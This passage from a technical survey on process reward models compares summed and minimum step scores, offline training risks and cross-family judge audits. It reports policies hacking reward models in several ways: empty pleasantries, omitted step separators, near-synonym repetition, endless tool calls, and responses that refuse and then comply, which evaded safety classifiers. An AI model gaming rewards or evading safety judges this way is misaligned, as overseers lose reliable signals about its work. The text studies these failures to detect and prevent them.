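Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules using a PRM they had trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and average accuracy reached 49.3%.

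Training on an answer key alone reached 48.3%, so the PRM seemed to do as well without any answers. Training with the PRM also took only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Results for the other two policies were similar, with the PRM 1.8 points ahead for one and 0.3 behind for the other. These comparisons favour the PRM somewhat, because Cheng and colleagues report the best version saved during each run, which a developer with only PRM scores could not have identified.

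### What the minimum leaves open

The policy in the run with the minimum also eventually hacked the PRM. At about step 270, accuracy on the training problems dropped sharply while the PRM's score rose. The policy had begun to answer maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment that used PRM rewards alone.

The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. An empty pleasantry such as "Thank you." contains no error and could begin a good solution. If it scored 0.7, the minimum would rank it above the correct solution in the table, which has a minimum of 0.5. The sum would rank it below, at 0.7 against 1.6. A further step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by padding a solution, but it also gains nothing by continuing one. Qwen's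 PRM was open to the same exploit in the AIME experiment.

Policies also exploited parts of the system outside the PRM. One version of PURE subtracted the average step score of other attempts from every step, which penalised attempts with more steps. The software used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped writing them, and the PRM scored each solution as a single step. In one example, the policy gave an isosceles triangle the wrong coordinates and calculated the length of a median as √545 instead of 30. Cheng and colleagues stopped the policy from leaving out blank lines by calculating the average so that it did not depend on the number of steps.

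Policies can also evade rules that give empty answers no reward. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined doubled PRM scores with some answer checks, long and repetitive answers began to pass the answer check at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues then used a test for repeated strings of text to mark repetitive answers as wrong. The policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the test did not detect, and training still collapsed.

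Cheng and colleagues conclude that hacking is inevitable when a PRM of this design is the only source of reward. They suggest that PRMs that write out their reasoning before scoring might avoid the problem, but did not test this.

### How the PRM's labels affect the exploit

Results from the unsupervised PRM call that conclusion into question. Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE to train three policies with it, and did the same with a supervised PRM that had the same base model, design and training solutions. The difference was that the supervised PRM had learned from human labels. Each combination had three runs of 532 iterations. The table shows when hacking appeared in runs that used PRM rewards alone:

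| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | About iteration 30 | About iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before iteration 50 | No sign by the end |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred iterations | No sign by the end |

The policies trained with the unsupervised PRM also did well on real problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three maths benchmarks after training with the PRM and 43.2% after training on an answer key. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 54.3% and 52.6%.

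So policies don't always hack a PRM within a run of ordinary length, even when the PRM reads from left to right. The runs without hacking might still have failed later, as Qwen2.5-7B did. The contrast with the supervised PRM may also depend on the training settings. Gadetsky and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ throughout, twice the rate Cheng and colleagues used when training on PRM rewards alone. The higher rate may help explain why their supervised PRM failed within 50 iterations, when the same policy had lasted about 270 steps in the earlier study. But they used the same rate with both PRMs, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them.

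The exploits also differed. Policies trained with the supervised PRM ended up writing empty or meaningless answers, even when answer checks supplied extra rewards for a tenth of the problems. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped, so its answer was relevant to the question but useless. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only the cases 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and received a score of 0.99.

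To find the source of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but with labels from the unsupervised PRM instead of human ones. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained against it, the policy stopped giving empty answers and instead wrote a complete solution as one long step. This suggests that the exploit a policy finds depends more on the pattern of labels than on how the PRM was trained. However, this is a single comparison on one policy, and it does not identify which feature of the human labels made empty answers score well.

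Better detection of mistakes does not seem to explain the unsupervised PRM's resistance to hacking. The unsupervised PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions into one score. The supervised PRM that Cheng and colleagues built averages 57.5, yet policies exploited it in every run that used only PRM rewards. The two PRMs have different base models, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the PRM with the best benchmark score may not be the hardest to exploit.

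A developer can see signs of these collapses without an answer key. The answers suddenly become much shorter, and KL divergence from the starting policy jumps as the PRM's score rises. An automatic stop based on length and KL divergence might catch these collapses, but it would be less likely to catch a gradual decline like the one in ALFWorld, or a policy that learns to write long, fluent and wrong solutions.

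### When step scores supplement an outcome reward

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, use step scores only to supplement a reward for the finished work. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, is an agent that edits film trailers. It inspects the footage with software tools and must deliver a result within 100 turns. Its four kinds of task include Content Selection, in which it picks shots, and Fine Cut, in which it adds sound and transitions. They trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

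The judge of single turns was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model with written instructions and not a trained PRM. It gave each turn +1, 0 or −1, and training used the average of three such judgments. The credit for turn t was

Aₜ = A_outcome + λ × A_process,ₜ,

where A_outcome compares the finished work with that of other attempts at the same task, and A_process,ₜ compares the judge's score for the turn with scores at the same point in those attempts. One run kept λ at 0.5. Another reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 out of 50, leaving only the outcome reward.

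| Training | Overall score | Content Selection | Fine Cut | Attempts cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Fixed λ | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Decaying λ | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With a fixed λ, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The trained agent made about 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after training on the outcome reward alone, and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Its Content Selection score was about what an agent would get by selecting every shot (0.478).

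The judge's instructions help explain this. A turn earned +1 if it produced new information relevant to the task, so looking at more footage could score well each time. The scores didn't account for how many turns the policy had already used, so each turn could look useful even if the task was never finished. Zhao and colleagues suggest that closer inspection and longer reasoning helped early in training but that the policy later overdid them. PURE's diagnosis doesn't fully cover this case, because each turn was credited only with its own process score, not with a sum of later ones.

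Step scores helped most on Fine Cut, where even the fixed λ beat the outcome reward alone. Attempts before training averaged 87 turns and mixed good turns with bad ones, which an outcome reward can't separate. But only Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the finished work, and it belongs to the same model family as the judge of single turns, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the two models share.

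Two of the tasks have an exact answer to compare with. The decaying λ did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone on Content Selection, but better on the task that asks the agent to put shots in order (0.552 against 0.500).

Zhao and colleagues ran each form of training only once, and they chose when to reduce λ after seeing the run with a fixed λ go wrong. The overall advantage of the decaying λ, 0.447 against 0.413, therefore needs to be confirmed on new runs. The damage from the fixed λ is easier to believe, since almost half the attempts hit a limit. Reducing λ to zero also requires an outcome reward to take over, so a developer who has only the judge's scores can't use this remedy.

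## What can go wrong when the data are fixed

A policy that trains on a fixed log can't search for new flaws in the PRM. In online RL with a frozen judge, that search causes collapses. Suppose a trick that fools the PRM appears once in 10,000 attempts. A log of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of containing it. An online policy that writes 512 attempts per update would produce it about ten times in 200 updates, even if rewards never made the trick more common.

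The exploits that remain are therefore mostly ones that ordinary policies already produce. Few logs of maths solutions contain an answer that is just "Thank you.", but many contain padding, confident accounts of unfinished work, and fluent solutions with a mistake in the middle. These look like normal work, so a policy that learns them may show none of the warning signs of an online collapse, such as answers that suddenly become very short.

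Offline training can still fail in five ways:

- The log contains attempts that the PRM overrates, and training copies them.
- The PRM learned from the same log that it scores, so it repeats errors in its training labels.
- The log comes from a different policy than the PRM's training data, which makes the scores less accurate.
- Training moves probability from logged outputs to outputs that the log does not contain.
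- The developer repeats the cycle of logging and training, which brings search back.

### Fixed and fresh samples with the same judge

Training one policy offline and another online with the same PRM would give the best evidence about the role of search, but no such comparison seems to have been published. *SPPD* (2025) proves that DPO on pairs of steps can follow the same gradient as online training, but only for a reward calculated from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, not for a PRM's scores.

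The closest experiment, by Lanchantin and colleagues, used Athene-RM-8B to score whole answers to open-ended requests. For each request, DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The runs that kept generating new answers had much higher win rates than the offline run, but their answers grew longer during training because the policies exploited Athene's tendency to give longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores for length when they chose which saved version of each policy to keep.

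Online training on Athene's scores alone also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. There is no matching figure for the offline run, so we can't tell from this experiment whether fixed data would have prevented the drop.

### Overrated attempts already in the log

Choosing the attempts with the highest PRM scores tends to select those the PRM overrates. Suppose all attempts at a task are equally good, and the PRM's scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score will be too high by about 0.10 on average with four logged attempts at the task, 0.18 with 16, and 0.25 with 100. The overestimate therefore grows as the log includes more attempts per task, but slowly.

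*OffSeeker* (2026) uses this kind of selection to train research agents. A fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and a language model scores them for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. *OffSeeker* pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total for DPO. If the language model wrongly places a bad attempt in the top two, that attempt is preferred in half of the task's pairs.

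In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a learned judge picks a worse option from a fixed set, and whether another model could detect its mistakes. They used OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, on the simulated tasks in LIBERO. For each starting situation, they recorded five short action sequences, one an existing training example and four produced by OpenVLA. Each sequence had at most eight commands and lasted up to 0.4 seconds, so the judge was scoring something closer to a step than to a whole attempt.

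A video model generated a video of each sequence from the starting image and the recorded commands. A reward model then predicted the sequence's utility from this video, the instruction and the commands. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that combines progress, pursuit of the right goal, handling of objects, smoothness and safety. The true utility came from the simulator's record of what actually happened.

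Kong and colleagues count a sequence as overrated if it meets three conditions:

- Its predicted utility is at least 0.58.
- Its true utility is at most 0.42.
- The prediction exceeds the true utility by at least 0.20.

A prediction of 0.60 for a sequence with a true utility of 0.41 just misses the definition.

They then trained an auditor, a small network that estimates the risk that a sequence is overrated. Its inputs are the reward model's predictions, their uncertainty, and simple statistics about the imagined video, such as sharpness. The full method replaces the existing example with the top-scoring sequence only if the predicted improvement is more than 0.15 and the auditor's risk score is at most 0.50. The policy then imitates the real recording of the chosen sequence.

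The table shows how each selection rule behaved in 384 test situations, and how often a policy completed its tasks after training on 800 other situations with the same rule:

| Selection rule | Replacements | Replacements worse than the existing example | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every existing example | 0 | None | 73.25% |
| Take the highest predicted utility | 310 | 71% | 74.23% |
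| Also require an improvement above 0.15 | 186 | 65% | 74.78% |
| Also require the auditor's approval | 111 | 53% | 76.25% |

Without a safeguard, the reward model usually replaced an example with a worse one. Average utility still rose from 0.444 to 0.460, so the good replacements must have helped more than the bad ones hurt. This may be why the policy improved slightly. Only 23 of the 310 replacements met the strict definition of overrated. The fifth of replacements with the highest risk scores contained 14 of these, and the fifth with the lowest contained one.

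The auditor accounts for only part of the 3-point gain. When Kong and colleagues allowed every rule the same 230 replacements, choosing those with the lowest risk gave 76.25% success, and choosing those with the largest predicted improvement gave 75.55%. The auditor did better in all three training runs, but by less than a point each time. The effect also varied between groups of tasks, with success rising from 43.00% to 48.73% on the longest tasks but falling from 83.73% to 82.73% on the Goal tasks.

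Much of the reward model's error came from the imagined videos. It picked the best of the five sequences 33% of the time from imagined videos and 51% of the time from real recordings, compared with about 20% for a random guess. A developer with recordings in the log should therefore score those instead. But even with real recordings, 165 of the 384 selections were worse than the existing example.

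The auditor also needs sequences with known true utility, which offline developers may not have. Because its main inputs are the reward model's own predictions, it learns where that model tends to fail, and a different reward model or log might need a new auditor. A test on a real robot gives some hope that the full method can transfer to a new setting. Without retraining either model, Kong and colleagues selected one recorded attempt from each of 60 groups. With the full method, 42 of the selected attempts finished cleanly, with no collision or similar fault, compared with 35 when they selected by highest predicted utility alone. They did not separate the effect of the auditor from the effect of requiring an improvement of 0.15, and they did not train a policy on the selected attempts.

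### A PRM that learned from the same log

A developer with one log may use it to train both the PRM and the policy. This is risky when the step labels are noisy. Suppose a step leaves a true 50% chance of success, and its label is the fraction of eight simulated continuations that succeed. At least seven of the eight will succeed about 3.5% of the time, giving a label of 0.875 or more. A log with 10,000 such steps will contain about 350 inflated labels.

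A PRM that memorises its training data will give those 350 steps high scores, and the policy will copy the steps. A PRM that was not trained on them has to score them from their content and would mostly give scores near 0.5. Memorisation also makes the PRM's error rate on its training labels too low to use in the coverage bound.

The developer can avoid this by splitting the log in two, training a separate PRM on each half, and using each PRM to score the other half. Attempts at the same task should stay in the same half, because they may share text. Each PRM then has less training data, and the split doesn't correct errors that both PRMs make, such as a preference for padding.

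Overlap can also help if the labels are accurate, since a memorised correct label is still correct. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the situations used to train the policy could come from the same source trajectories as the reward model's training data, while the test situations could not. The labels came from real executions in the simulator, so the reward model may have chosen better in the policy's training data than in the tests. The policy might then improve less on a completely new log.

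### A log from a different policy

In the opposite case, the log differs too much from the PRM's training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that RL moves a policy away from the outputs that its reward model learned from, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar text. An offline developer can have the same problem before training starts if they use an existing PRM on another model's log. Dontsov and colleagues got poor results with a standard maths PRM on text from reasoning models, which suggests that the problem can be serious.

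A log that mixes attempts from different policies creates a further risk. Suppose two policies solve tasks equally well, but the PRM scores one policy's attempts 0.1 higher because their style is more common in its training data. Advantage-weighted regression with β = 0.1 would give those attempts e (about 2.7) times as much weight. The trained policy would shift towards that style, and its average PRM score would rise without any gain in success.

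If the PRM adds a constant bonus to one policy's scores on a task, comparing each attempt only with others by the same policy at the same task removes the bonus. This doesn't help if the PRM also ranks that policy's attempts in the wrong order. To detect wrong rankings, the developer has to check a sample of attempts from each policy against the true reward.

### Probability that moves outside the log

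Some training methods can make a policy produce outputs that nobody logged. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training cuts the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls because the preferred response is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, but the 14.9 percentage points of probability that the two have lost must go to other responses.

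Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that the loss can leave the policy almost completely undetermined. Their example has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons of the first two. If the reference model assigns equal probability to those two, the loss is the same whether the policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each 0.5% and the unlogged third response 99%. They also trained small networks on a single preference in a toy task with three choices at each step. During training, the logged trajectories became less likely, while some unlogged ones became much more likely.

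In their main experiments, they trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. IPO aims for a fixed difference between the two responses' log-ratios, and SLiC stops increasing the difference once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than the one in the dataset.

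Win rates first rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. When β allowed the policy to move far from the reference model, the best results usually came after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for online training fitted the curve well, although a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fitted about as well. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

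These policies never generated samples during training, so the decline cannot come from online search. No reward draws probability towards a particular unlogged output, but Rafailov and colleagues found that the changes in probability still followed response length, most strongly in the smallest model. A policy that learns from slightly longer preferred answers may therefore write answers longer than any in the log. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rates, so length was only part of the problem.

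The decline in win rate was hard to detect from the training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones was closely related to the win rate. A fall in the probability of preferred responses was not a reliable sign either, because win rates at first improved while this probability was falling. Choosing when to stop training would have required an outside measure of quality.

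Imitation with positive weights is safer in this respect, because its objective only rewards putting probability on logged outputs, though the trained network can still generalise badly in new situations. Negative weights, such as those that standardised reward-weighted fine-tuning gives to below-average attempts, push probability away from logged outputs, and nothing in that part of the objective controls where it goes.

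Later work tries to keep DPO's simplicity while limiting the damage. Huang and colleagues use their chi-squared penalty. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, instead train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them with a worst-case rule that favours outputs on which they agree. An output that one policy has made likely by accident should then lose out if another policy gives it a low probability. Barla, Nevali and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified setting in which each response has its own independent probability. Like Huang and colleagues' guarantee, it requires the data to cover only one policy well.

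Agreement between the policies helps less if one PRM labelled all the data. Each policy would learn from different examples, but the labels would share the same scoring errors. If the PRM scored padding too highly, every policy would learn to pad, and the worst-case rule would not remove the padding.

### Repeated rounds of logging and training

A developer who is pleased with an offline-trained policy may use it to collect a new log, score that log and train again. Each round is offline, but across rounds the policy learns from samples it generated.

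Suppose one logged attempt in 10,000 uses a trick, and the PRM scores it 0.5 above everything else. Advantage-weighted regression with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the trick by about 148. After one round, the trick appears in 1.5% of attempts, which a developer might overlook. If each new policy generates the log for the next round and the PRM stays the same, the trick appears in 69% of attempts after two rounds and in more than 99% after three. Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect on these odds as one round at β = 0.05, so repetition weakens the limit that β was meant to place on how far the policy moves from the original log. A new log can also contain tricks that the earlier one lacked.

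Frequent new samples also restore most of the benefits of online training. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the answer-generating model every ten training steps and got a win rate of 81.6% on AlpacaEval, close to the 83.1% from fully online training. Answers also grew longer in these intermediate runs. Training called "mostly offline" can therefore behave much more like online training than the name suggests.

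Retraining the reward model on new true labels makes repeated rounds of policy training safer. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a large reward model standing in for people labelled the answers, and a smaller reward model was trained on those labels. The policy then trained online with the smaller model's scores. In the first round, the true score, given by the large model, fell below zero after KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between the two models' scores shrank with each round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

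Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping the labels from all earlier rounds and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from that round. In one such setup, the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. These experiments used online RL with outcome reward models and small language models. Offline rounds would probably go wrong more slowly, but the same two precautions make sense for them. Collecting new labels each round matters most, because without them every round repeats the PRM's original errors. Choudhury's ALFWorld agent improved over three rounds with a PRM that he retrained each time on outcomes from the real game.

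### Online training after a cautious start

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that when offline training prepares a policy for online RL, a cautious offline stage makes reward hacking more likely later on, even though the policy starts close to familiar data.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general chat preferences, using β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each of the three policies online on GSM8K maths problems, with rewards from three frozen Qwen3-1.7B models that each scored the whole answer. The true reward was GSM8K accuracy. They divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and added up the positive gaps over the run. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

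The evidence for a general effect is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three values have only six possible orders, so a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. They report no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the totals would vary at the same β. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy also depended on β during online training, so the three policies differed in their online training as well as their offline training.

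The measure is hard to interpret. As Sahoo and colleagues define it, a negative gap means that the proxy has risen less than the true reward, relative to where each started. Yet they describe the gap as mostly negative and take this to mean that the proxy overestimates true performance. The total counts only the periods when the gap is positive. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value near zero. A figure that large could arise if accuracy was 0% at the first measurement and 36% at a later one. Differences between the totals may therefore partly reflect each run's starting values.

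The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's outputs less varied, which moves them away from the reward models' training data and makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the three policies started with almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their choices are), about 0.81 to 0.82. The policy with the highest β gained a little entropy during online training, and its answers were the closest of the three to the reward models' training data. The reward models did disagree more about its answers, as the explanation predicts, but the average disagreement rose only from 1.80 to 2.09.

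The paper's proposition is that entropy never rises as β increases, but the proof given for it ends with the opposite result, that entropy never falls. The proof also omits a term for the reference model. When that term is included, entropy can rise or fall as β increases.

The experiment used outcome reward models, so we could conclude little about PRMs from it even if its evidence were stronger. It does give reason to doubt that caution during offline training provides lasting protection. A high β keeps the policy near its reference model only while offline training runs. Once the policy is trained on its own samples, scored by a frozen reward model, it can again learn to exploit that model's errors.

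## Auditing reward judgments with a model from another family

A developer can't find a PRM's errors by looking at its scores, because a wrong step that the PRM misjudges gets the same high score as a right one. People can find such errors, but paying them to read a whole log is rarely affordable. A cross-family audit is a compromise in which a model from another family re-judges a sample of the steps, and people check far fewer cases, mainly those where the two models disagree. The auditor can be a general language model with written instructions, so it doesn't need examples with known outcomes, unlike the auditor that Kong and colleagues trained for robots.

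### The procedure

The audit has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the PRM's judgments, with extra draws from the high scores.
2. Remove the PRM's scores from the sample.
3. Have the auditor judge each step.
4. Count the steps that only the PRM accepts (suspected false acceptances) separately from those that only the auditor accepts (suspected false rejections).
5. Send the disagreements to people, mixed with a random selection of agreements, without showing either verdict.
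6. Train the policy, then repeat the audit on what it now writes.

High scores need more attention because the policy learns to copy the steps that receive them. A developer who uses advantage-weighted regression can sample attempts for the audit in proportion to their training weights. In the earlier example of four logged attempts with β = 0.1, this raises the chance of drawing the overrated attempt from 25% under uniform sampling to 72%.

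Oversampling part of the log distorts the estimated overall error rate, so the developer has to correct for it. Suppose half of 1,000 sampled judgments come from the top-scoring tenth of the log, and 12% of those are wrong, compared with 4% of the others. The sample's error rate is 8%, but weighting each group by its share of the log gives an estimated overall rate of 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%.

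Hiding the PRM's score prevents the auditor from copying it. Both models must also judge steps by the same criterion. If the PRM estimates the chance of success and the auditor checks for mistakes, a correct step in a hopeless attempt will get a low score from the PRM and pass the audit, although neither judgment is wrong.

A false acceptance trains the policy on a bad step, while a false rejection wastes a good one. A PRM that makes 50 false acceptances and no false rejections has the same agreement rate with a perfect auditor as one with the reverse pattern, but the two need different remedies.

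Offline training makes the audit more useful because all the scores exist before training starts, so the developer can check the training data and remove or relabel bad steps before they affect the policy. In online RL, the policy keeps generating new steps, so an audit always lags behind training. Methods such as Digi-Q have part of this problem because they score newly sampled actions.

A clean audit of the log gives little information about the trained policy, which may reach situations the log doesn't cover. If running an agent is expensive, the policy can generate next steps from logged histories without executing them. These steps show how its choices have changed, but not what would happen if it carried them out.

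None of the experiments below re-judged a PRM's step labels and then trained a policy offline on the corrected data. Most used online RL with one score per response, so they provide only indirect evidence about how well this procedure would work.

### What an agreement rate can hide

Suppose a PRM and an auditor each accept 90 of 100 steps and give the same verdict on 90 of them:

| | Auditor accepts | Auditor rejects |
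|---|---|---|
| PRM accepts | 85 | 5 |
| PRM rejects | 5 | 5 |

Two judges who each accepted 90% of steps at random would already agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value is low here because each judge rejects only half of the steps that the other rejects. For example, the auditor rejects five of the ten steps that the PRM rejects. PRM data usually contain far more correct steps than incorrect ones, so two judges can have a high agreement rate overall but still agree poorly about which steps are wrong.

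Kappa measures agreement between judges, not their accuracy. Two judges that overrate padding in the same way will have a high kappa, and an audit that compares only their verdicts will miss the problem.

For example, suppose the PRM has accepted 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. The auditor also wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. The value of the audit then depends on how many of the PRM's errors the auditor repeats:

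| Share of the PRM's errors that the auditor repeats | Wrong steps exposed | Right steps flagged | Steps both accept | Wrong steps among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 45 | 935 | 80 (8.6%) |
| 20% | 80 | 45 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |

Fewer than a third of the steps the first auditor flags are wrong, so deleting every flagged step would remove more good steps than bad ones. People therefore need to check the disagreements.

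People also need to check some agreements, because checking only disagreements misses the errors both models make. A developer who counted only the errors that the first auditor flagged and people confirmed would estimate that 2% of accepted steps were wrong, when the true figure is 10%. In a random sample of 100 agreements, people would find about nine errors with the first auditor and two with the second.

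### How often families make the same mistakes

A model from a second family is more useful the more its errors differ from those of the first. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) marked models' answers to maths and science problems right or wrong and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families (Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi).

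A short calculation relates these figures to an audit. If two judges both have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). Dividing by e gives the share of the first judge's errors that the second repeats, which is e + ρ(1 − e). With an error rate of 10%:

| Second judge | Error correlation | Errors repeated | Errors exposed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
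| The same model, run again | 0.68 | 71% | 29 |
| Another model from the same family | 0.52 | 57% | 43 |
| A model from another family | 0.47 | 52% | 48 |

By this estimate, a model from a second family would still miss about half of the errors. Most of the improvement comes from using a different model, and choosing one from another family adds little. Even that small advantage is uncertain, because on three of Liu's five benchmarks, errors were slightly more correlated between families than within the Qwen family. Without AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the average correlation is 0.49 both between families and within Qwen. These correlations are for solving problems and may differ for judging steps.

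Safety judges show a similar overlap in their errors. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev rated 30 as safe with at least 93% confidence. Two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three.

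Some shared errors come from conventions that all the models have learned. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Liu's four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 questions. Two of these were grading errors. In one of the other four, all the models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. Unanimous answers were rare on GPQA, and only 76.9% of them were right by the original grading, compared with 99.5% on MATH-500. Agreement between families is therefore much better evidence of a correct answer in some subjects than in others.

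Models with different names may also have overlapping training. For example, SeekJudge learned from the outputs of DeepSeek and Gemini, so neither would be an independent auditor for it.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, which matters most when the policy, the reward and the evaluation all come from that family. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *ARBOR*, with agents that search the web to answer questions. The policies were Qwen3 models. During online RL, Qwen3-Plus compared pairs of attempts against written criteria for good searching, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient. These comparisons supplemented a reward for the final answer. Qwen3-Plus also graded the answers in the final tests.

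Liu and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had played no part in training, grade all the final answers again. The table shows ARBOR's gain in accuracy over training on the answer reward alone:

| Policy | Gain according to Qwen3-Plus | Gain according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |

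Favouritism by Qwen3-Plus therefore explains little of the measured gain. But both judges compared short answers with a reference answer, a task in which a judge's preferences can have little effect. DeepSeek did not re-judge the comparisons of search behaviour that supplied the process reward. Those could still contain errors, and an audit of a PRM would have to check them.

### What people found when judges agreed and disagreed

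Lee and colleagues then used Jev's probabilities as a reward in online RL for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Other judges scored the policies' responses for measurement only. Two people labelled 200 responses from late in training, so disagreements between models can be compared with human judgment.

Most of the suspected false acceptances were not errors according to the final human labels. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of harmful. Of the 18 flagged as unsafe rather than controversial, 11.1% did. Counting every flag as an error would therefore have overstated the number of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed by a factor of seven to nine.

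The other judges also missed most of the errors that people found. Jev had confidently passed ten responses whose final human label was harmful. GPT-4o-mini, which judged Jev's uncertain cases in some training runs, caught none of the ten. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught at most one each.

Catching one out of ten cases is compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 45%, so ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The human labels are also uncertain. The two people often disagreed (κ = 0.21), and for each of the ten cases, at most one of them had labeled it harmful before they settled on a final label. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be borderline cases. Step labels in tasks without a clear answer have the same uncertainty, so auditing them requires written rules and more than one person per case.

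Agreement was more reliable for ordinary responses. Of the responses that Jev and Qwen3Guard both called safe, 0.1% were harmful, after correcting for how Lee and colleagues had chosen the sample. The rate was this low partly because harmful responses had become rare. Agreement would be much less reassuring in a log where one in ten accepted steps is wrong.

The audit result also depended on which model did the auditing. In two further runs that used WildGuard as the reward, the rate of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard. According to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose in both runs, in one case from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful requests. Most of the additional responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. Nobody checked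 these cases by hand, but a developer who audited only with Qwen3Guard could have concluded that nothing had changed.

An audit should report the number of undetected errors as well as their share of all errors. In the main Llama run with Jev's probabilities, harm that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests. Its share of the remaining harm rose because the harm that Jev could detect fell even faster during training. An auditor who looked only at the share would have suspected that the policy was learning to evade Jev.

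Turning Jev's probabilities into yes-or-no rewards increased undetected harm by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The policies still looked safer than the original on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

### When the gap between judges changes

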